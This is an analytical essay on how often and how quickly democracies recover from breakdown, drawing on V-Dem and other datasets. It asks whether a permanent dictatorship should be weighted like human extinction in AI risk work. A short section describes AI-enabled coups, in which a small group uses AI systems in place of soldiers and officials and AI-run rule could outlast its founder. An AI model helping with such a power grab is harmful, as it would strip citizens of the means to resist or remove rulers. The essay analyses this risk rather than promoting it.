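# How recoverable is democratic breakdown, and should AI risk work weight it like extinction?

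## Backsliding, breakdown, extinction and lock-in: what is being compared

A democratic breakdown occurs when a country stops meeting the minimum standard of a democracy and becomes an autocracy, whose rulers do not answer to citizens through free elections. Countries can recover from a breakdown. In 1976 Argentina's armed forces overthrew President Isabel Perón and took power. Civilian government returned soon after the military lost the Falklands War to the United Kingdom in 1982, and at the end of 2025 Argentina was still a democracy, though a weakening one. Humanity could not recover from extinction, because no one would remain to repair the damage.

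Although democratic breakdown and extinction seem very different, some researchers who study risks from advanced artificial intelligence compare them because they think AI might close off the ways dictatorships have ended in the past. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever end would share the permanence that makes extinction so bad. Judging that claim requires some terms from political science and moral philosophy.

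### Failing and coming back

*Democratic backsliding* is the step-by-step weakening of elections, courts, media and other checks, usually by an elected government. In Greece, for example, the government of Kyriakos Mitsotakis gradually weakened the rule of law and attacked media freedom from 2020 onwards, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The decline seems to have paused in the past two years, and Greece is still a democracy. The report is the yearly survey of V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that produces the largest global dataset on democracy.

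*Autocratization* is the broader term for any substantial and sustained move away from democracy. It includes backsliding, military coups and the hardening of existing autocracies, as when the Emir of Kuwait dissolved and suspended the National Assembly in 2024.

Breakdown is harder to date than a coup would suggest, since many democracies fade out over years. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, use an explicit test. A democracy has broken down when it falls below the minimum threshold and then either stops holding multiparty elections, holds one that is not free and fair, or stays below the threshold for five years. This keeps brief dips out of the count: India slipped under the line in the 1970s and climbed back before it met any of the conditions. Hungary did meet them. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010,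 and V-Dem classes it as an autocracy from 2018. (The scores stop at the end of 2025, before the Hungarian election of April 2026.)

"Recovery" can mean a return to democracy after breakdown, as in Argentina after military rule, or a reversal of decline before breakdown, as in Poland and Brazil. V-Dem's term *U-turn* covers both, because it means autocratization followed within five years of its end by substantial democratization. The definition would even fit a dictatorship that hardened and then loosened. A *durable recovery* is a return to democracy that holds its regained level for at least five years. This is a modest requirement, and a recovery that meets it can still fail. Turkey's democracy broke down in the coup of 1980 and returned with the elections of 1983, but Maerz and colleagues date its next decline from 2007 and its next breakdown from 2014.

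A *consolidated dictatorship* is one that has stopped changing because its rulers have little left to fear from rivals. Nord and colleagues give Russia, and Turkey since its second breakdown, as examples. Both have dropped off the list of autocratizing countries because autocratization succeeded and their scores levelled out at the bottom. "Consolidated" describes only how steady a regime is now, not how long it will last.

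Political scientists address that further question with a hazard rate, here called the *annual recovery rate*, which is the chance that a dictatorship still standing at the start of a year gives way to democracy during it. At a hypothetical constant rate of 5 percent, about half of dictatorships would be gone after fourteen years, and fewer than one in a hundred would survive a century. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs, such as rule by one group, that becomes so stable that it lasts indefinitely. For a dictatorship, this means the annual recovery rate has dropped to zero, or so close to it that the difference no longer matters.

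### How researchers measure democracy

Every figure for how often democracies fail or return depends on how someone decides which countries are democracies. V-Dem has so far asked more than 4,200 experts to rate particular features of a country's politics, such as how far the government censors the media. Around five experts rate each case independently, and a statistical model corrects for raters who are stricter or more erratic than others. The project then combines the ratings into indices from 0 to 1.

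Two of these indices matter most. The Electoral Democracy Index measures the minimum that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought a democracy needs: elected officials, clean elections, wide suffrage, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive by courts and parliament, civil liberties and the rule of law. A country's score can fall on one index and barely change on the other. In the United States, for example, the liberal index has dropped by 0.218 since 2023 while the electoral components have stayed stable.

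Half of the electoral index is a weighted average of the component scores and the other half is their product, so a very weak component lowers the index more than it would if the index were only an average. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are five components with equal weights. A country that scores 0.76 on all five has an average of 0.76 and a product of about 0.25, which gives an index of 0.51. A country that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.2 on clean elections has the same average, but its product is 0.13 and its index is 0.45.

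In this example the gap between 0.51 and 0.45 determines whether the country can count as a democracy. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) sorts countries into four types. To count as a democracy, a country must score above 0.5 on the electoral index and above 2, on scales from 0 to 4, for both real multiparty competition and free and fair elections. The table gives the four types with V-Dem's counts for 2025.

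| Regime type | What defines it | Countries in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No real multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature | 35 | China, North Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too unfair, or with too little freedom around them, to hold rulers to account | 57 | Russia, India, Hungary |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections and an electoral index above 0.5 | 56 | United States, Poland, Argentina |
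| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus effective courts and legislature, individual liberties and the rule of law | 31 | Denmark, Japan, Uruguay |

Some countries are so close to the threshold for democracy that the experts' disagreement could put them on either side. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but say the true number might be anywhere from 74 to 95. V-Dem also lets its experts revise past ratings as new information comes in, so users should not compare scores from different yearly releases, as V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) explains.

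Other datasets classify each country as democratic or not in each year, instead of scoring it on a scale. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland require more than one legal party, a popularly elected legislature and executive, and at least one handover of power under the same electoral rules. Coders can apply this rule with little judgment, but it excludes real democracies in which the governing party keeps winning. Boix, Miller and Rosato require free and fair legislative elections and voting rights for a majority of men. Geddes, Wright and Frantz require reasonably fair, competitive elections in which at least a tenth of the population can vote. Lührmann and colleagues found that their classification disagreed with the established ones on 7 to 12 percent of country-years.

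Datasets disagree about which events count as democratic breakdowns. Maerz and colleagues identify 65 breakdowns between 1900 and 2019. Boix, Miller and Rosato's data register only 26 of them, and Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland's register 11, partly because the latter start in 1946 and end in 2008. In Argentina, the yes-or-no datasets treat Juan Perón's return to office in 1973 as a transition to democracy, which Maerz and colleagues consider a mistake that comes from looking only for single events. If they are right, it is doubtful that the 1976 coup ended a full democracy, although everyone agrees that Argentina became one after 1982. A recovery rate therefore depends on which breakdowns are counted, and two careful researchers can get different rates from the same history.

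### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) defines it, in the version most people now use, as a risk that could bring intelligent life from Earth to a premature end, or permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a good future. If the risk comes true, the result is an *existential catastrophe*. Bostrom classifies risks on a grid of scope and severity. An existential risk has to affect all or almost all future generations, and its severity has to be "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life.

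Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Bostrom notes that this could happen if a stable global regime blocked further technological change. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that people realize only a small part of the value they could have had and cannot feasibly put it right afterwards. In the fourth, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which are later permanently ruined. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could belong to the second class if it prevented technological maturity, or to the third if it reached maturity but realized little of the possible value.

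Ord (2020), a philosopher, reaches nearly the same view in *The precipice* with a shorter argument. He defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, which leaves us permanently stuck with a bad set of futures. Those futures might involve human extinction, a collapse of civilization that cannot be reversed, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization is intact but has little or no value.

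The reasoning for classing dictatorship with human extinction goes back to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would end human history. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, extinction would prevent about 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of ordinary length.

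When most of the loss from a catastrophe lies in the future, the number of people it kills immediately matters less than how much of that future is lost. A regime that killed nobody but kept all later generations in misery could be nearly as bad as extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) makes a similar comparison for one person, with both death and a lifetime prison sentence among its examples of "terminal" harm.

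The same arithmetic gives little weight to temporary disasters. A world dictatorship that lasted a thousand years and then fell would take up one millionth of Parfit's billion years. Bostrom accepts this implication and calls a delay of even several million years "brief" in this context. The result depends on his simplifying assumption that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Anyone who gives more weight to people alive now, or to their grandchildren, will consider a thousand years of tyranny much worse than the arithmetic implies.

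So an ordinary democratic breakdown is not an existential catastrophe on either definition, however terrible it is for the people under it. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, say a collapse of civilization counts only if it is global and irreversible. By that rule, a permanent dictatorship in one country doesn't count because it is not global, and a worldwide dictatorship that later falls doesn't count because it is not irreversible. A permanent worldwide dictatorship does count, provided it also wastes most of what the future could have held. Members of the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems safe, name "permanent global totalitarianism" next to extinction in their own definition.

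The comparison between lock-in and extinction depends on permanence, because there have been many cruel dictatorships and some very large ones, but none that anyone can show to be eternal. Permanence is also where the comparison is weakest. Extinction is permanent by its nature, unless another intelligent species evolves on Earth to take our place, which Bostrom considers and judges far from certain. For a dictatorship, permanence is a prediction about what people will manage to do over a very long time.

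Bostrom points out that extinction is a matter of fact, whereas calling a future "dismally flawed" takes a value judgment. A rich, peaceful world under one unremovable ruler might strike some people as an existential catastrophe and others as merely unjust. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether such a catastrophe should be defined as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. If a world regime had a 99 percent chance of lasting for ever, humanity's potential would arguably remain, since it might yet get out, but nearly all of the expected value would be gone. The expected-value definition is more useful for dictatorships because nobody will ever be able to certify that a regime is permanent. It also makes catastrophe a matter of degree, which the *extinction weight* measures as the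 loss from one political catastrophe divided by the loss from human extinction.

### Why AI researchers took up the question

Until recently, people who worked on existential risk from AI worried mostly about systems that escape human control. They became interested in dictatorship because they thought the same capabilities could serve a few humans just as well. An *AI-enabled coup* is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI systems for work that once needed many cooperating people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. In its profile *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, partly because it would probably be hard to reverse. It argues that strikes and uprisings lose their force when machines do the work and the fighting, and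 that an AI-run government could outlast its founder.

The weight given to this danger affects practical choices because reducing one AI risk can increase another. 80,000 Hours concedes that a dominant AI developer without rivals would have less reason to skimp on safety, which might make an AI takeover less likely. That monopoly would also put enormous power in very few hands. People who expect a resulting dictatorship to pass, as Argentina's did, may accept that risk, but they would have much less reason to if they thought the dictatorship might never end.

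## How often and how quickly democracies have recovered

Published estimates of how often democracies recover range from more than half of cases to one in 25. All of them use V-Dem's democracy scores, so the gap comes mostly from how each researcher defines a decline, a recovery and a finished case.

### How many came back

In a 2025 presentation, V-Dem researcher Nord counted 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, of which 102 (52 percent) became U-turns. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. A decline begins when a country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts as autocratization only if the total drop reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in a single year or by 0.10 over five years, or when it stops moving for five years. For a U-turn, the gap between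 the decline and the rise that follows can be at most five years, and the rise must also reach 0.10. Nord and colleagues acknowledge that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but they chose it partly because most countries hold at least one election in that time.

A small difference in timing can therefore decide whether a recovery counts. Argentina had two military dictatorships of about seven years each, beginning in 1966 and 1976. The first is part of a U-turn because democratization started five years after the decline ended. For the second, the gap was six years, so the list omits Argentina's return to democracy, which has lasted ever since.

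The 52 percent also includes many countries that did not start as democracies. Of the 98 U-turns in the 2024 paper, which used data up to 2022, 54 began in autocracies. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) likewise object that the 68 cases in which a country returned to roughly its old score include 36 that started and ended undemocratic, with Kuwait appearing twice.

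A V-Dem policy brief from January 2025 has more useful figures. It covers only declines that began in democracies, of which there were 99 from 1900 to 2023, 64 of them after 1993. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent. Among the 49 episodes since 1994 with a known outcome, the decline stopped before breakdown in eight, and democracy broke down in 41. Of those 41, 54 percent (about 22) recovered in a U-turn.

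That 54 percent is provisional because some of the countries could still recover. At the end of 2023, 28 countries that had been democracies when their decline began were still declining, and 13 of them had already broken down. The brief's totals only add up if those 13 are among the 41. If none of them recovers, the recovery rate stays at 54 percent, and if all of them do, it rises to 85 percent. The final rate will probably be nearer the lower end, since long declines seem harder to reverse.

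V-Dem usually puts the start of recovery at about five years after the decline began. In the 2024 paper, the average U-turn had 2.9 years of decline, 2.4 years at the bottom and 3.7 years of recovery, or nine years in total. The years at the bottom and in recovery together came to about twice the length of the decline. Declines have also become longer, averaging 3.9 years in U-turns since 1994, compared with 2.4 years before.

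The averages of five and nine years are not forecasts for a country whose democracy has just failed. They cover only countries that made a U-turn, which has to begin within five years of the end of the decline. They exclude countries that took twenty years or are still waiting, so the typical wait after a breakdown must be longer.

Nord and colleagues suggested that about 28 of the 40 declines under way at the end of 2022 could turn around if the success rate since the mid-1990s held. There is little sign of that so far. *Democracy Report 2026* lists 44 countries as autocratizing and 18 as democratizing at the end of 2025, and only ten of the 18 are U-turns. The comparison is loose, because some other U-turns finished in between and dropped off the list. Still, 41 percent of the world's people now live in countries becoming less democratic, against 5 percent in countries becoming more so.

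Of the ten countries with current U-turns, five (Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland) turned around before democracy broke down, and three (Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia) did so afterwards. Mauritius was the quickest. It became an autocracy in 2023, changed its government at the 2024 election and was a democracy again in 2025. Zambia regained democratic status in 2022 and lost it again in 2025, although it still qualifies as a U-turn under V-Dem's rules. The other two, Benin and Thailand, have improved a little but remain autocracies.

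### How long the recoveries last

Zambia's path is common, according to Bianchi and colleagues. They counted a return to democracy after a U-turn as lasting if the electoral index did not fall by more than 0.05 over the next five years. Before 1994, 81.8 percent met this standard. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, a rate they report as 10.5 percent, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

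Those percentages do not match the authors' own counts of 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after. Two out of 21 is 9.5 percent, while 10.5 percent is two out of 19. No whole number out of 19 gives 81.8 percent, although 18 out of 22 does. The authors probably divided by a slightly different set of cases from the one they describe. They also note that five of the 21 later recoveries ended in 2022, the last year of their data, so nobody could yet assess them. Excluding those five gives two out of 16, or 12.5 percent.

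The footnote corrects for too little. Because the data stop in 2022, no recovery completed after 2017 could have lasted five full years by then. The list that Bianchi and colleagues worked from has four more U-turns that ended between 2018 and 2020, in Sri Lanka, North Macedonia, Guinea-Bissau and Ukraine. These countries had time to fail the five-year test by 2022 but not to pass it. If all four are among the 21, the fair comparison is two out of 12, or about 17 percent. The published figure is therefore somewhat too pessimistic, but most recent recoveries still do not last under any of these corrections.

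The test is also strict, because it counts a drop of 0.05, half of what V-Dem requires to call a decline autocratization. A country that recovered to 0.70 and then slid to 0.64 would fail the test but still be a democracy by any normal standard. So a failure rate of nearly 90 percent does not mean that nearly 90 percent became dictatorships again.

The contrast with the years before 1994 also needs care, because the earlier group contains different kinds of breakdown. Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands lost their democracies to German occupation and regained them when the Allies won the war, with their old parties, courts and habits largely intact. Bianchi and colleagues criticize V-Dem for grouping the Dutch case with a coup in Argentina and the misuse of executive power in South Korea. Their own comparison has the same problem, since durability must have fallen partly because recent breakdowns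 happened in weaker democracies and mostly from within.

Somer and McCoy (2026) avoid this mixture in *Alarm or Caution?* by looking only at backsliding. They count continuous declines that lasted at least five years and lowered a country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index by at least 0.1 in total. They exclude any decline faster than 0.084 a year, the average annual drop that coups have caused since 1990. Twenty-five countries have met these criteria since 1990. Only four of them, Guatemala, Poland, Czechia and Sri Lanka, got back to their original score, and only Sri Lanka has stayed there for more than five years.

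That gives an apparent recovery rate of 16 percent, or 4 percent for durable recovery, but most of the other 21 cases were unresolved when Somer and McCoy wrote. Nine countries, including Mexico and Hungary, were still declining. Six, including Botswana and the Philippines, had only recently begun to improve. The last six, including Bolivia, Moldova and Serbia, had started to recover and then slipped. Excluding the fifteen countries that were still declining or had only just begun to improve, four of the remaining ten recovered. Ten cases are very few, but 40 percent is close to what V-Dem finds.

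| Study | What it counts | Result | What happens to unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Declines that began in democracies since 1994, coups included | Of 49, 8 avoided breakdown and about 22 came back after it | Leaves out 15 democracies that were declining but had not broken down |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Recoveries since 1994 that ended in democracy | Of 21, 2 held their level for five years | Five that ended in 2022 cannot be assessed, and others are too recent to pass |
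| Somer and McCoy | Countries with slow backsliding since 1990, coups excluded | Of 25, 4 regained their old score and 1 kept it for five years | Keeps all 15 open cases in the total |

The studies also disagree about individual countries. Somer and McCoy count Sri Lanka as the only lasting success, but Bianchi and colleagues treat it as a failure because its president tried to replace the prime minister unlawfully in 2018 and the old ruling family won the next election. Somer and McCoy find that Poland is back at its original level, but Nord and colleagues put it below its 2015 level at the end of 2025. The researchers used different indices and different yearly releases of the data, which is enough to change the verdict on a country close to its old score.

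### A worked example

If 100 democracies started to decline and did as well as those since 1994, about 84 would break down, at V-Dem's rate of 41 out of 49. V-Dem says that 42 percent of all such declines end in a restored democracy, so 42 of the 100 would come back after a breakdown. Taking 54 percent of the 84 gives 45 instead, because the two published percentages do not quite fit, and V-Dem warns that the many ongoing episodes make its recent figures uncertain. If 10.5 percent of the 42 then held their level for five years, about four of the original 100 would have a durable recovery, or about seven at the corrected rate of 17 percent.

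This calculation is rough because it multiplies rates from two studies that covered different cases. Bianchi and colleagues start from U-turns that ended by 2022, and V-Dem from declines up to 2023. The result also leaves out the 16 democracies that never broke down, some of which are doing well. It counts the other 42, which broke down and did not recover in time to count as a U-turn, as permanent failures, although some will become democracies later, as Argentina did.

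The four in 100 figure measures how often a country recovers quickly and then stays steady. The comparison with extinction depends instead on the chance that a dictatorship never ends, and frequent relapse is weak evidence about that. Bianchi and colleagues describe the pattern as volatility. People in a volatile country live badly, but the country isn't locked in, because its autocrats keep losing power too. Levitsky and Way (2023) similarly argue in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience* that most of the democracies founded between 1975 and 2000 have survived partly because authoritarian rule is hard to consolidate.

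### Is there a ten-year limit?

V-Dem claims in its policy brief that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its previous level after a decline of more than ten years. Beyond that point, it describes reversal as "close to impossible". This would matter a great deal here if it were true.

Read literally, V-Dem's claim about long declines concerns how long a country's score keeps falling, not how long the dictatorship lasts. A coup usually drives the score to the bottom within a year or two, and it then stays flat, so the decline is over even if the dictator rules for decades. The Gambia was one of Africa's few long-standing democracies until a coup in 1994. Its voters removed the ruler in the 2016 election, and Nord and colleagues now count it as a democracy. Chile returned to democracy in 1990 after more than sixteen years under Augusto Pinochet.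 Neither case contradicts V-Dem's claim, but both show that a country can return to democracy after more than ten years of dictatorship.

Bolivia is a test of the narrower claim, which is about slow declines under elected leaders. Its scores fell from 2006 under President Evo Morales, and democracy broke down in 2019 after the authorities annulled an election. It was an electoral democracy again by 2021, and in 2025 an opposition candidate won the presidency, ending nearly twenty years of rule by Morales's party. Bolivia therefore returned to democracy after a thirteen-year decline, but it is less clear whether it returned to its previous level. In the 2024 paper, Nord and colleagues classed it among the few U-turns that end well below where they started, and Somer and McCoy say its recovery has stalled.

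Sri Lanka is nearly another exception. Mahinda Rajapaksa became president in 2005, and the country's scores began to improve only after he lost the election ten years later, in 2015. V-Dem does not count this against its rule because the scores had stopped falling about four years before the election.

There may also be too few cases to rule out recovery after a long decline. The brief does not give the number of democracies whose decline lasted more than ten years. If there were ten and none recovered, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 26 percent, since at that rate ten cases would produce no recoveries about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). With twenty cases, the limit would be about 14 percent. At either rate, recovery would be unlikely but far from impossible. Several of the longest declines, in India, Serbia and Hungary, were also still going on at the end of 2025,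 so nobody could count them as failures yet. Hungary's had lasted more than fifteen years when it voted in April 2026, so what happens there is the most direct test of the claim.

If recovery does get rarer with time, this may be partly because countries with strong courts, united oppositions or incompetent autocrats tend to recover early, leaving those where recovery was always going to be difficult. A ruler who survives ten years has probably also used that time to pack the courts and weaken the press, which makes recovery harder. Both effects are likely to be at work, and they are hard to separate in the data.

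The brief's advice to act early does not depend on the ten-year limit and would make sense even if late recoveries were fairly common. In successful recoveries, the opposition stopped the decline after about four years and began to reverse it after about six, roughly one electoral cycle.

### Can expert ratings bear this weight?

All three counts depend on changes of 0.05 or 0.10 in an index that V-Dem builds largely from expert judgments. Political scientists disagree about how far to trust the index. *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes a split between those who think democracy has gone into reverse and those who think it has only stopped growing. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* takes the second view, arguing that disappointed observers mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a decline.

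The main challenge to the expert ratings came from Andrew Little and Anne Meng in 2024. They collected indicators that need little judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because news about democracy has become gloomier, and so give lower scores for the same behaviour, though they did not claim to have proved this. The experts may still be right, because modern autocrats may well prefer methods that experts notice but these indicators don't capture, such as pressuring judges or having friends quietly buy newspapers.

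If Little and Meng are right about pessimism, and scores drift down by slightly more than 0.01 a year with no real change in democracy, the drift over five years would be enough to make a stable democracy fail Bianchi and colleagues' test. It would also create some false declines, and it would hide some real recoveries because a country would have to improve by more than 0.10 to score a gain of 0.10. The durability figure since 1994 is therefore the most exposed to this kind of error.

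But experts can also err in the other direction. When an opposition wins on promises to restore democracy, experts may raise the country's scores before much has changed, then lower them again when the promises fail. The data would then show too many U-turns, and too many relapses after them. This hardly matters for cases like Mali, where the coups in 2020 and 2021 are clear without expert judgment. It matters more for Zambia, where the change since 2022 has been restrictions on opponents and the media, which are much more a matter of judgment.

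The choice of measure also affects how often declines end in breakdown. V-Dem estimates that about four in five do. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down. Part of the difference may come from where countries start. The average U-turn since 1994 began at 0.54 on the electoral index, just above V-Dem's threshold for democracy of 0.5. A country at 0.54 falls below that threshold if it loses 0.10, the smallest drop that counts as autocratization, while a country at 0.85 could lose 0.30 and stay above it.

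### What this means for rich, old democracies

Most of the evidence on recovery comes from poor and young democracies. Of the 32 U-turns in the 2024 paper that began in 1994 or later, 13 were in sub-Saharan Africa, ten in Asia and the Pacific, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and six in Europe, all in Moldova, North Macedonia or Ukraine. Many of the countries are small, such as Comoros, Fiji, the Maldives and Solomon Islands. South Korea is the only rich country in the group.

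Four countries account for 16 of the 98 U-turns. Argentina and Ecuador have had five each since 1900, and Bangladesh and Thailand have had three each. Because the recovery rate counts episodes, a country whose democracy breaks down and recovers five times adds five successes, even though most people would not call its history a success.

Most of the older, richer democracies on the list are there because of war. Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway all recovered after foreign armies drove out the occupiers. The list has no case since 1994 of a rich, long-established democracy that broke down from within and then recovered, mainly because such democracies have hardly ever broken down. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, the political scientist Robert Kaufman cites a 1997 finding by Przeworski and colleagues that no democracy had failed in a country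 with an income per person above $6,055 in 1975 dollars, the level Argentina had reached before its 1976 coup. Daniel Treisman also concluded in 2023 that breakdown is extremely rare in rich, long-established democracies.

This is good news about the risk of breakdown, but it leaves the chance of recovery almost unknown. We might expect a rich country with an educated population and many independent organizations to recover quickly. But a ruler who overcame all of those protections would be unusually strong, and might be harder to remove than a typical autocrat. There are too few cases to know which effect is larger. This uncertainty matters for AI risk because the United States is one of the two countries that lead in AI.

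The United States scored 0.85 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index before Donald Trump's first term and 0.73 at the end of it. Its score partly recovered to 0.79 by 2023, then fell to 0.57 in 2025, and its world rank dropped from 20th to 51st in one year. Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years, though it remains an electoral democracy. They calculate that a decline of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India. The American decline is too fast to count as backsliding under Somer and McCoy's rules, since the drop of 0.18 in 2025 is more than double the drop an average coup causes in a year.

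In January 2025, a V-Dem policy brief named the United States, Brazil and Poland as recent examples of democracies that had survived backsliding. By March 2026, V-Dem listed the United States among the countries moving fastest toward autocracy. The US recovery had lasted about three years, much like the recoveries Bianchi and colleagues describe in poorer countries.

People who distrust expert coding can reasonably object to the American score because its fall comes almost entirely from items outside V-Dem's main election indicators, and many of those items require judgment. V-Dem updates most of its election indicators only in election years, so the 2025 ratings still reflect the 2024 election, which it considers free and fair. Among the other items, experts lowered their rating of how likely Congress is to investigate the executive from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4.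 Some evidence that power moved to the president is easy to check. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. But careful people can disagree about whether power moved far enough to return American democracy to its 1965 level, where V-Dem's index puts it.

The November 2026 elections were the first outside check. Staffan Lindberg, who led the team behind the 2026 report, had called them "a critical test" in the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies*. According to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, Democrats defeated the president's party and took both houses of Congress, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House. They won Senate seats in states that Trump had carried, including Texas. The United States therefore passed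 on the kind of indicator that Little and Meng prefer, which is whether governments can lose elections.

The result should also affect the weakest component of V-Dem's score for the United States, Congress's limits on the president, because an opposition majority has strong reasons to investigate. But a V-Dem policy brief reports that legislatures can do very little to halt autocratization once it has begun. In Brazil and Poland, recovery started when voters replaced the government itself, which Americans cannot do before the 2028 presidential election.

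## How long established dictatorships last and how they end

Nearly half of the democracies that have broken down since 1994 did not make a U-turn. They joined a much larger group of countries that had been dictatorships for decades, many of which had never been democracies. That group's record is the best guide to how long a breakdown lasts once the chance of a quick recovery has passed.

### Rulers, regimes and countries

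Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and recorded how each one began and ended. Their data cover 4,587 country-years.

The 280 cases are regimes rather than individual rulers. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and whose interests they have to respect. When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, replaced him, so the same group stayed in charge and the regime continued. In Iran in 1979, clerics drove out the Shah and arrested most of those who had held power under him, so one dictatorship ended and another began with no democracy in between.

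How long dictatorship lasts depends on whether one measures leaders, regimes or unbroken periods of dictatorship. The average dictator lost power after about seven years, and the median regime lasted 14. Unbroken periods of dictatorship, which can include several regimes, had a median length of 23 years in one dataset and 28 in another. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another dictatorship. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

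| Type of dictatorship | Who controls policy and promotions | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Senior officers, who can restrain one another | 8.5 years on average; about 13 percent fell each year | Democracy, more often than not |
| Personalist | One man, whether soldier or civilian | 15.0 years on average | Usually another dictatorship, but democracy about half the time since 1990 |
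| Single-party | A ruling party | 22.7 years on average | Usually another dictatorship, but democracy about two times in three since 1990 |
| Monarchy | A royal family | About 2 percent fell each year | Democracy in only one country out of eight (Nepal) |

The averages in the table come from Geddes's first classification (1999), as Brownlee (2009) reports in *Portents of Pluralism*. That classification left out dictatorships that lasted less than three years, so the averages are probably somewhat too high. In the newer data, military and personalist regimes together have a median duration of only eight years.

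Part of the difference between types may come from what happens to rulers after they lose power. Officers can return to the army and party leaders may still have a party, but a personalist dictator usually has no institution to protect him. After losing office, 69 percent of personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent of single-party rulers. Across all types, 60 percent of dictators avoided all three fates when democracy followed, compared with 27 percent when a new dictatorship did. But even when democracy followed, only 36 percent of personalist rulers avoided them. These rulers therefore have good reason to fight to the end, which pushes their opponents towards force. Geddes and colleagues note that their figures do not establish this as the cause of the difference, because weak institutions might produce both one-man rule and the failure of democracy after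 it.

Dictatorships would have shorter lifespans under the definition in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), which sets a lower bar for calling a government a new regime. Where the two datasets overlap, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 dictatorships and 207 periods of democracy. For example, Djuve and colleagues divide the Shahs' Iran at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, on the grounds that an elected prime minister had held real power before the coup. The time a country waits for democracy depends much less on where one regime is taken to end and the next to begin, so it is the better measure here.

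### Turning counts into a recovery rate

If the annual recovery rate is constant, the share of dictatorships that survive to year t is exp(−rate × t), where exp is the exponential function and a rate of 5 percent is written as 0.05. The average duration is 1/rate. The half-life, the time by which half have ended, is 0.69/rate, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 5 percent a year, dictatorships last 20 years on average, and 37 percent last longer than that.

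The yearly rate of recovery is the number of recoveries divided by the number of years in which one could have happened. *Institutionalising electoral uncertainty and authoritarian regime survival* (Bernhard, Edgell and Lindberg, 2020) covers 4,232 country-years from the data of Geddes and colleagues, during which dictatorships gave way to democracy 98 times and to another dictatorship 110 times. Democracy therefore replaced a dictatorship in about 2.3 percent of country-years, and a dictatorship ended either way in about 4.9 percent.

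The formulas fit what Geddes and colleagues observed fairly well. A rate of 4.9 percent a year gives a half-life of 14 years, the same as the length of their median regime. A rate of 2.3 percent gives a half-life of 30 years, slightly longer than the median stretch of unbroken dictatorship. At that rate, 31 percent of dictatorships would last fifty years without an interval of democracy, and about 10 percent would last a century.

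The 2.3 percent rate is the relevant one for estimating when a country's people will be able to choose their government. But for one group's rule to be locked in, the 4.9 percent rate would also have to fall to almost nothing. Ugandans gained no freedom when General Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote in 1971, but the coup showed that Obote's rule had not been locked in.

The 2.3 percent annual rate is probably too low for a democracy that has just failed. If about 54 percent of them recover within a decade, as V-Dem's figures suggest, they recover at a rate of seven or eight percent a year. Few dictatorships in the postwar data had replaced a well-established democracy, so most had less of a democracy to restore.

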